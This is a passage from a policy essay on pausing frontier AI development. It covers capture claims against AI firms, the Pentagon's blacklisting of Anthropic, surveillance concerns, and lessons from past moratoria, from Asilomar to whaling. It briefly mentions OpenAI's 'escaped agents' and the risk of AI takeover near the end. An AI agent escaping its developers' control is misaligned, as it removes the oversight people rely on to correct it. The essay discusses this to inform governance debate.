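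Hendrycks alleges corrosive capture when he complains that companies blocked narrow technical rules for years. The attempts to override state AI laws fit the same pattern, since they would have removed rules without putting much in their place, and large AI companies and investors supported them. But the Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, so this was mostly attempted capture. Donors don't always get what they want from a president either. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz backed Trump in 2024, partly because they disliked the Biden administration's AI policies. In June 2026 Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, mocked them because Trump's government was by then restricting new models. He thinks they had really wanted access and power.

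### Is Amodei's pacing plan a moat?

Karpf thinks that Anthropic is winning the AI race, that all of Amodei's pacing proposals would benefit it, and that it would revise them if they got in its way. He believes Amodei is sincere but objects to a plan that would make rivals adopt tests and audits Anthropic already uses. He would rather see the FTC enforce existing law more aggressively, as would Lina Khan, its former chair.

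Others are less charitable. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) treats the chief executives' apocalyptic warnings as misdirection. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A slower race would let the leading companies spend less on training.

Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives critics another reason for suspicion. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending these models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, which, according to Masnick, left Anthropic as the only leading developer that hadn't signed. Free models compete with the ones Anthropic sells, so limits on them would help its business. But nobody can recall an open model once it has been released, so someone with no stake in Anthropic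 might want the same limits. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since it sells chips to people who run open models.

Some evidence counts against the moat theory. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan, and rivals don't usually welcome a scheme to keep them behind. But they might welcome an agreement that let all the leaders spend less and kept newcomers out, so their support is poor evidence that the plan would serve the public. Anthropic also lacks the political influence that capture requires, at least in the White House. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reports that Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown and lashed out at the company.

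By Carpenter and Moss's standard, nobody can yet show that the plan is capture, because no policy has changed. Even if Anthropic would profit from the plan, that wouldn't make it bad, just as seat-belt makers' profits don't make seat-belt laws bad. Suppose a rule prevents $10 billion of expected harm, costs $1 billion to comply with, and raises prices so that customers pay Anthropic an extra $1 billion. Society as a whole is still $9 billion better off, and customers could reasonably accept the higher prices.

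A better test is whether each part of the plan would still make sense if Anthropic were in last place. Embedded evaluators would, because a careless company in last place needs watching as much as the leader does. A speed limit would too, and it might slow the leader most if AI would otherwise have helped it widen its lead. A rule that accepted only Anthropic's preferred tests or evaluators would not make sense, and Congress could avoid it by letting an independent body approve several.

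### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also use their power over AI companies for reasons that have little to do with safety. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the company's Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

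On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide its services, on the ground that they were essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

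Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The government justified its three actions solely with a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of them. Officials later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Their only remaining argument was that they couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what it had said to the press. Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

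On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges voted 2–1 for the government and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

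Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, had criticised Lin's decision on similar grounds, arguing that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin had allowed, but a much weaker reason to label the company a security threat. Lin had also found that Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and that its restrictions existed only in the contract.

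The appeals court's reasoning could apply to other companies. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the supply chain risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so whether a company avoided the label would depend largely on whether officials trusted it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, objects that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If they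 are, the public might never hear about the next dispute over surveillance.

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts, but contractors may do other business with it. On 13 October, it asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

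All this happened without a licensing law, so avoiding one doesn't protect companies from vindictive officials. Officials used the government's power as a customer in February and export controls in June. But a licensing law would give them more power. The Pentagon could take away Anthropic's military business, whereas a hostile licensing office could stop the company from selling a new model to anyone. Courts would help, but Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban, which is long enough for a frontier company to lose its lead.

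### Surveillance and world government

Hodak fears that a pause could lead to a surveillance state, and Belrose fears a permanent tyranny. These objections are stronger against a long pause than a short one. A country that left the agreement could become extremely rich, and governments have failed for decades to close tax havens, where there is much less to gain. So a lasting pause might need a world authority able to overrule any country. Training also gets cheaper, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor small computers and suppress research papers. Even if the pause ended, the authority might not give up its powers.

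In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagined the extreme version, in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones so that officials can stop anyone from building a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Supporters of a pause reply that they want to inspect data centres, which intrudes on very few people. How intrusive enforcement would be depends on what inspectors have to watch:

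| What inspectors watch | Who is affected | When a pause would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and chip sales | A few manufacturers and their customers | From the start |
| Large data centres | AI and cloud companies, and some government agencies | From the start |
| Clusters of more than 16 advanced chips | Many universities and ordinary businesses too | When small clusters become dangerous, or earlier as a precaution |
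| Research on training methods | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | When better methods would defeat the limits on chips |
| Personal computers | Almost everyone | When one of them could train a dangerous model |

A rough calculation shows how quickly inspectors might have to move down the table. If training today's best model takes 100,000 chips, a cluster of 16 could do the same work in the same time once methods had improved 6,250-fold. That would take a little under four years at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, and more than eight at the slower rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. If the pause cut progress to a third of its speed, the figures would be about 11 and 25 years. People already live with today's models, so the real danger would come somewhat later than these figures suggest.

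A pause of a few years could therefore probably work without surveillance of the public. Hodak's objection is weak against the first years of Hendrycks's plan, which covers only the largest training runs, but Hendrycks wants the pause to be indefinite. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict research from the start. That would seriously limit the freedom of a fairly small group and would need strong legal protections, but it would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's surveillance necklaces.

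The treaty wouldn't require a world government, but it would let the United States and China pressure countries that never agreed to it. People in those countries could reasonably object that two governments they hadn't elected were deciding how much AI they could have.

Leaving AI alone could also lead to mass surveillance. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about whether AI could be used for this in the United States, which had no pause and no licensing law. An AI system can read every message a government collects, which once would have required more police officers than any country could afford. Opponents of a pause who fear a surveillance state have to consider how much easier it would be to run one with more capable models.

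### Where the power would go

| Regime | Who gains most power | Easiest abuse | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Executives and large investors | Buying the absence of rules | Competitors, lawsuits, elections |
| Licensing | The agency and whoever can dismiss its head | Delaying a critic's licence | Published standards, judges, Congress |
| A pause in one country | Officials who grant exemptions | Exempting the military or political allies | A narrow statute, judges, an expiry date |
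| A pause by treaty | The American and Chinese governments | Restricting everyone else while cheating | Each country's ability to leave |

If AI remains roughly as powerful as other important technologies, laissez-faire spreads power most widely, because customers can change suppliers and no official can stop a whole industry. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, laissez-faire could concentrate power more than either alternative, because whoever built superintelligence first might no longer need customers or fear courts. A treaty would give two governments a great deal of authority, but that authority would be preventive. Governments could abuse it, but less easily than they could abuse a superintelligence of their own.

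Licensing gives officials more opportunities for favouritism than a simple pause. If five companies each release three models a year, an agency makes 15 decisions a year and could use each one to reward a friend or punish a critic. Under a pause with one limit and few exemptions, officials have much less to decide until it is time to lift it. So someone who distrusts the current government might sensibly prefer a short, uniform pause to a flexible licensing system, even if licensing would work better if officials were honest.

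Congress could require written reasons and quick access to a judge. It could also make a licensing office independent of the president, but that protection may not hold. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the FTC, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

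## What past moratoria and bans achieved

Nobody has paused frontier AI, but scientists and governments have halted other work that frightened them. Those halts provide some evidence about whether rivals would cheat on a pause, how many exemptions officials would grant, and whether anyone would use the time well. Five questions help to compare the cases: what people stopped, who complied, how anyone detected cheating, what people did with the time, and how the halt ended.

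### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of gene-splicing experiment, but not others. The first kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the second spliced in DNA from animal viruses.

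All scientists complied with the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret experiment might have escaped notice, but it would have been fairly pointless because scientists earn credit for a discovery by making it public, as Fredrickson (1991) points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Fredrickson later ran, also paid for most of this research in the United States and could withhold funding.

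In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume the suspended experiments. They had little new evidence about the risks. When James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, called for its end, one of the organisers asked him what had changed in six months. The moratorium had stopped the experiments that would have shown how dangerous the work was, and Belrose makes the same objection to an AI pause. But the scientists did develop a new precaution, which was to use weakened bacteria and viruses that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over", and only four or five opposed the final statement.

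The halt had lasted seven months. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of precaution. It began to relax them at the end of 1978, when the danger looked small.

Once money was at stake, the guidelines proved harder to enforce than the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene in 1977. A researcher there used a ring of DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified, and the team went on studying the results after discovering the mistake. The breach became known through a rumour. The biotechnology company Genentech avoided the rules legally by building an artificial insulin gene, which they didn't cover.

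Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibit research. It is good evidence that academics who share a funder can agree to a short pause, but much weaker evidence that companies that already have customers and shareholders can.

### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property. The controversial kind makes dangerous viruses deadlier or more infectious, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding such work on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. It also encouraged scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

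The NIH identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists running them to assess whether the pause applied. Seven projects later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022). Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* cites the NIH's director as giving figures of 21 projects and 10 exemptions. By either count, officials exempted more than a third of the projects.

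US officials used the pause in funding for gain-of-function research to study the risks and write a review process, and lifted the pause after 38 months, in December 2017. The new process then reviewed only four projects in about six years, perhaps because very few scientists wanted to do such work or because the NIH referred too little of it. *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, records that the reviewers accepted two projects with changes and rejected the riskiest parts of the others. Critics argue that both the pause and the review should have covered an NIH grant for bat coronavirus research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH says that the project did not meet the definition of research covered by either. An AI pause that exempted narrow models would invite similar arguments over definitions.

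In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The office missed that deadline (Reason, 2025), and the replacement took 441 days. The Sanders–Casar bill would similarly pause advanced AI until an agency had written its rules, so any delay by the agency would lengthen the pause.

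The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is stricter than the old process. It bans federal funding for dangerous work and lets an independent body audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their research isn't covered. But it acknowledges that stopping all such work, including privately funded research, would take a new law, which Congress hadn't passed almost twelve years after the first pause.

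### Modified crops in Europe

In the late 1990s, as public opposition grew, European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops, though they never formally adopted a moratorium. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes a political decision to give no more approvals until a stricter system was in place. Compliance was easy to check, because a company couldn't legally sell a new crop without a public approval.

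The governments used the halt to write that system. In July 2003 the European Union introduced rules requiring food with more than 0.9% genetically modified content to be labelled and traced through the supply chain (GMWatch, *Commission approves Syngenta's maize*, 2004). The halt ended on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of sweet corn after ministers failed to reach a decision. This was the first new approval since mid-1998 (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*).

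The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's unofficial moratorium on genetically modified crops. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay", according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel didn't decide whether the crops were safe. American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year (CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*).

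The halt kept modified crops out of the European market, but farmers elsewhere increased their planting from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. An American AI pause might have a similar effect if Chinese companies kept developing AI. Europe's strict rules lasted much longer than the halt. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to exempt some gene-edited plants from them, a change that Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the most radical in three decades.

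### Gene-edited babies

Editing an embryo's genes can change every cell of the resulting child and of that child's descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Many countries already banned the practice. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, a few with exceptions.

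Despite calls for a moratorium on using edited human embryos to start pregnancies, the scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of twin girls in Shenzhen to protect them from HIV. He announced their birth in November 2018, just after a journalist at MIT Technology Review had found the experiment in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several American scientists had known about the plan, but none had publicly raised the alarm. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

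In March 2019 Berg, by then in his nineties, joined 17 other scientists in asking governments to ban the creation of gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Governments never agreed on a global moratorium, though China tightened its own law. When another summit met in March 2023, no other scientist had publicly announced a gene-edited baby.

So informal disapproval, backed by national laws, seems to have stopped nearly everyone from creating gene-edited babies. Stopping nearly everyone may be enough for gene editing, where a breach harms a few children and their descendants, but not for a technology where a single breach could cause a catastrophe. He Jiankui also wanted to be famous, which made him easier to catch than a secret government project would be.

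### Nuclear tests

Bans between military rivals are a harder test. In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off more than 50 bombs in about two months, including the largest ever exploded. It could hardly have done so without preparing during the halt.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because instruments couldn't always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, and because the governments disagreed about how many inspections to allow. The United States had asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union had offered two or three. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside its rival's territory, mainly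 by sampling the air for radioactive dust.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. France and China, which hadn't signed, continued until 1974 and 1980. Radioactive fallout fell sharply, which greatly benefited public health. But countries kept developing weapons by testing underground. They have carried out about 1,500 underground tests, most of them after the treaty. The world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in 1986.

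A limit on large AI training runs could have a similar result. Governments would stop the large runs, which inspectors can see, while researchers improved their methods and trained smaller models. The limit might still be worthwhile, but it would slow AI much less than one would expect from the number of cancelled runs.

### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, making and stockpiling them, took effect in March 1975. It now has 188 member states but still no provisions for verification, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

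The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons facility but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

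Imperiale and Casadevall call the Biological Weapons Convention a remarkable achievement and note that in 50 years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. But the convention was also supposed to stop states from making the weapons, and it did not always do so. An AI treaty with the same record would be a disaster if, as Barnett fears, a model could be dangerous before anyone released it.

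The Soviet programme is the strongest historical evidence against relying on treaty signatures. It is also evidence against relying too heavily on whistleblowers, since its scale stayed secret for well over a decade even though it employed so many people.

### The ozone layer

Supporters of international agreements cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 more often than any other success. Gan mentions it as evidence that rivals can reach difficult agreements. The protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone protecting the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Governments at first agreed to halve production, but by 1992 they had decided to end nearly all of it, with deadlines of 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99%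 of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls.

Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell replacements. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

Some factories cheated anyway. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, even though countries reported almost no production. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. Campaigners found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas, and the Chinese government cracked down. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before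 the increase.

The scientists didn't need China's permission, because the wind carried the evidence abroad. But they took about six years to expose the cheating. The ozone layer could survive that delay, whereas in Gan's base case an AI rival could overtake a paused leader within 12 months. Secret AI training also doesn't release a gas that neighbouring countries can measure.

### Whaling

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25–7 to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting in the 1985–86 season. It allowed indigenous communities to keep hunting, and under its founding treaty any member could issue permits to kill whales for science. Members could also opt out by objecting. Norway did so, and resumed commercial hunting in 1993.

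Japan used the scientific exemption to kill thousands of whales and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme didn't qualify as scientific research. Japan stopped that programme but started another. It left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, though only in its own waters.

Soviet fleets cheated on earlier whaling limits by failing to report about 180,000 of the whales they killed between 1948 and 1973. The full extent became known only in the 1990s, when Soviet biologists released the real records. Large-scale cheating later became harder, as observers sailed with the fleets and scientists used DNA tests to identify protected species in whale meat on sale.

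The International Whaling Commission was supposed to assess whale numbers and reconsider the moratorium's zero catch limit by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method of setting quotas, which it accepted in 1994, but members never agreed on how to supervise hunting and never lifted the moratorium. Opponents of whaling had come to see the halt as permanent, though Japan had expected it to end. The moratorium saved many whales, but Japan eventually left the commission, which shows the risk of asking a country to accept a temporary halt and then refusing to end it.

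### Why some held and others failed

Five conditions might explain these results: a substitute for the banned activity, few actors, visible violations, low military value and a defined end. The entries below are judgements, and others might reasonably disagree with a few of them.

| Case | Substitute | Few actors | Visible violations | Low military value | Defined end | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
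| Gene splicing | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for seven months |
| Gain-of-function funding | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, with many exemptions |
| EU crop approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, inside the EU |
| Gene-edited babies | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | One known violator |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, for the three original members |
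| Biological weapons | Partly | No | No | Disputed | No | No |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes | No | Yes, with one large breach |
| Whaling | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only on paper | Mostly |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Yes, for now | Partly | No | Depends on the law | Untested |

The record best fits the view that bans and moratoria hold when violations are easy to see and few actors are involved. Both conditions were missing for biological weapons and gene-edited babies, where restrictions were broken. The gene-splicing pause held even though nobody could see violations, but it was short and a scientist would have gained little by cheating.

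A weapon's low military value matters less than it appears to, because the 1963 treaty restricted tests of the most powerful weapons in the world, though it still let rivals test them underground. Rivals in these cases never gave up a weapon they valued highly unless they had a substitute.

Countries don't seem to need a defined end to comply with an agreement, since those on nuclear tests and CFCs had none. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) found that none of the major arms and environmental treaties it examined had termination clauses with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. A treaty may not need an end if everyone wants to be rid of what it bans, but a pause probably does if members hope to resume the activity, as Japan's departure from the whaling commission suggests.

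The small number of actors is the factor that most favors restricting frontier AI. So few companies build the leading models that AI compares well on this factor even with CFCs, though the number will probably grow as training gets cheaper.

During a pause, customers could keep using existing models and narrow AI, so they would lose less than people would by doing without refrigerators. But companies and governments that want superintelligence have no substitute for it, which is a problem for a pause. DuPont could replace CFCs with a different chemical that did the same job, while an AI company couldn't sell a safe superintelligence until researchers learned how to build one.

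How easily violations can be seen depends on what the pause prohibits. Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that nuclear weapons need rare materials and visible facilities, while the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy. He exaggerates the difference, because the largest data centres are about as conspicuous as nuclear plants, but he is right that research on methods is harder to see. In visibility, a limit on huge training runs is therefore more like the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and a ban on research is more like the Biological Weapons Convention.

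The military value of AI is high and rising. Given that, and judging by these cases, a short pause on the largest training runs is plausible between rivals if each could check the other's data centres. A decades-long ban on research would have no successful precedent among these cases.

### Missing cases and favourite cases

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argued on Verfassungsblog in 2022 that history is more encouraging than this, because people forget technologies that nobody built. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Even when people remember an abandoned technology, they may wrongly assume that it would never have worked.

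This error could be large. Suppose that countries consider 100 technologies, build 60 and abandon 40. If historians know about all 60 that countries built but only 10 of those they abandoned, they will find restraint in 10 of 70 cases, or 14%, when the real figure is 40%.

But countries often abandon a technology because it is expensive or useless. If that explains 30 of the 40 cases, restraint stopped only 10 of the 70 technologies worth building, also 14%. Maas recognises that motives are hard to separate and doesn't claim that restraint on AI would be easy or wise. He thinks AI lacks some features that made restraint easier elsewhere, such as a long development period with no products to sell.

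Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also thinks restraint is common, and lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution. One of these examples shows that a halt can last for decades and still be a mistake. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The experts at Asilomar also greatly overestimated the danger of gene splicing, though their short pause did little harm.

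The opposite worry is that advocates pick the cases that went well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws on four earlier arrangements to support a mechanism for pausing AI, but states that none of them governs anything quite like compute. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on precedents for restraining AI, questioned whether Europe has a moratorium on genetically modified crops, since it imports many of them and grows one.

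Other attempts at control failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work on the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Researchers have concluded that rivals won't accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead, so an AI pause that freezes America ahead of China could fail for the same reason. The United States also loosened its limits on exporting encryption software in the 1990s, partly because businesses needed encryption. In 1996 the government stopped treating most commercial encryption as a munition, as *Restricting dangerous research* explains.

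By a generous count, six of the eight halts mostly held. They are famous cases rather than a random sample, and their goals ranged from protecting whales to preventing plagues. Even if they had been drawn at random from all past halts, they would prove little, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 35% to 97%.

The five conditions are no more certain. Answering yes or no to each gives 32 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most a quarter of them. None of the eight closely matches frontier AI. People also chose the conditions after they knew how the cases had ended, which makes it easy to find a pattern that wouldn't hold in the next case.

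A single case can still show that something is possible. The Soviet programme shows that a government can sign a ban and secretly break it on a huge scale, and the CFC-11 investigation shows that outsiders can sometimes catch violators without entering their country. These cases are better reasons to design a pause carefully than to predict that it will succeed or fail.

| Halt | What people stopped | Who complied | How cheating came to light | What they did with the time | How it ended |
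|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Apparently everyone | No checks; a rumour exposed a later breach of the guidelines | Designed safer methods | A vote by scientists |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Federal money for work on three types of virus | Funded scientists, apart from those exempted | Scientists assessed their own projects | Wrote a review process | The review process replaced it; a new suspension began in 2025 |
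| EU crops, about 1998–2004 | New approvals | EU governments | Approvals were public | Wrote labelling and tracing rules | One approval, before the trade ruling |
| Gene-edited babies, since 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Nearly all scientists | A journalist and the scientist's own announcement | Held summits and tightened some laws | Still discouraged or illegal in most places |
| Nuclear tests, since 1963 | Tests above ground, in space and under water | The three original members; France and China stayed out | Air samples, other sensors and satellites | Tested underground | Still in force |
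| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Making and stockpiling them | Most members, as far as anyone knows | A leak, then defectors | The Soviet Union built a secret programme | Still in force, without inspections |
| CFCs, since 1987 | Nearly all production, in stages | Nearly every country | Air samples and undercover campaigners | Switched to substitutes | Still in force |
| Whaling, since 1985–86 | Commercial hunting | Most members; Norway opted out and Japan left | Observers, DNA tests and released records | Counted whales and devised a quota method | Still in force, long after its planned review |

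## What a pause would buy and how it would end

In August 2026 Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta urging them to pause AI development, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). He repeated the call in public on 3 September, this time citing the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of OpenAI's escaped agents. Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, and asked, "Pause to do what?" Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that Patel would support a pause just before AI systems begin to improve themselves very fast, which developers would have to use to ensure those systems were well monitored, aligned, and able to align their successors.

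The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* pointed out that Sanders also hadn't explained when work could resume. A government will find it hard to tell when to end a pause if it doesn't know what the pause is for.

### Uses of the time

| Use | What it needs | Would it stall in a long pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing faults in existing models | Today's models and plenty of chips | Eventually, as researchers learn what these models can teach |
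| Aligning much more capable models | Preferably those models | Yes, for the parts that need testing |
| Better tests for dangerous abilities | Today's models to develop a test, stronger ones to check it | Partly |
| Protecting weights and research secrets | Engineers, guards and money | No |
| Training inspectors, writing laws, negotiating with rivals | Officials and political support | No, though interest may fade |
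| Helping workers, schools and hospitals to adjust | Experience with today's AI | No |

Research on existing models would probably remain useful for a while. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks better grading of models during training will help for the next few generations. But according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. He wants labs to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a rapidly improving system, and American labs could no longer risk slowing down. His proposal answers Patel's question well, because labs don't need stronger models to improve their security, and outsiders could test that security by trying to break in.

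The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks alignment research will go fastest once developers have a system that is nearly ready to launch. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, while researchers examine the real system and use it to help them. He then assumes fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and almost none after that. If this schedule is right, developers should hurry to build that system and pause just before launching it. But nobody has measured the schedule, and a pause may be hardest to enforce at that point, because a dangerous model would already exist and a thief could copy it.

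*AI pause the case for ASAP* adds that stopping takes time, so a government that waits for the perfect moment will overshoot it. The essay also argues that one pause would make a later one easier. Bostrom fears the opposite, that people would see an early pause as pointless and refuse another. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), one speaker similarly objects that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. Gain-of-function research slightly supports the essay's claim that one pause makes another easier, since the American government paused funding for it in 2014 and again in 2025.

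Carlsmith wants to use AI systems for much of the alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. The rules of a pause would then have to leave researchers enough compute and capable enough models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who doubt that today's humans can solve the problem, would use the time to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. Copying a human brain into a computer might eventually produce faster researchers, but fewer than 500 people work directly on that now.

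None of this happens automatically. Companies that can't train new models might use the spare chips to serve more customers. One commenter in *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* says a pause works only if people use it to work on safety, and isn't sure they would.

### The cost of waiting

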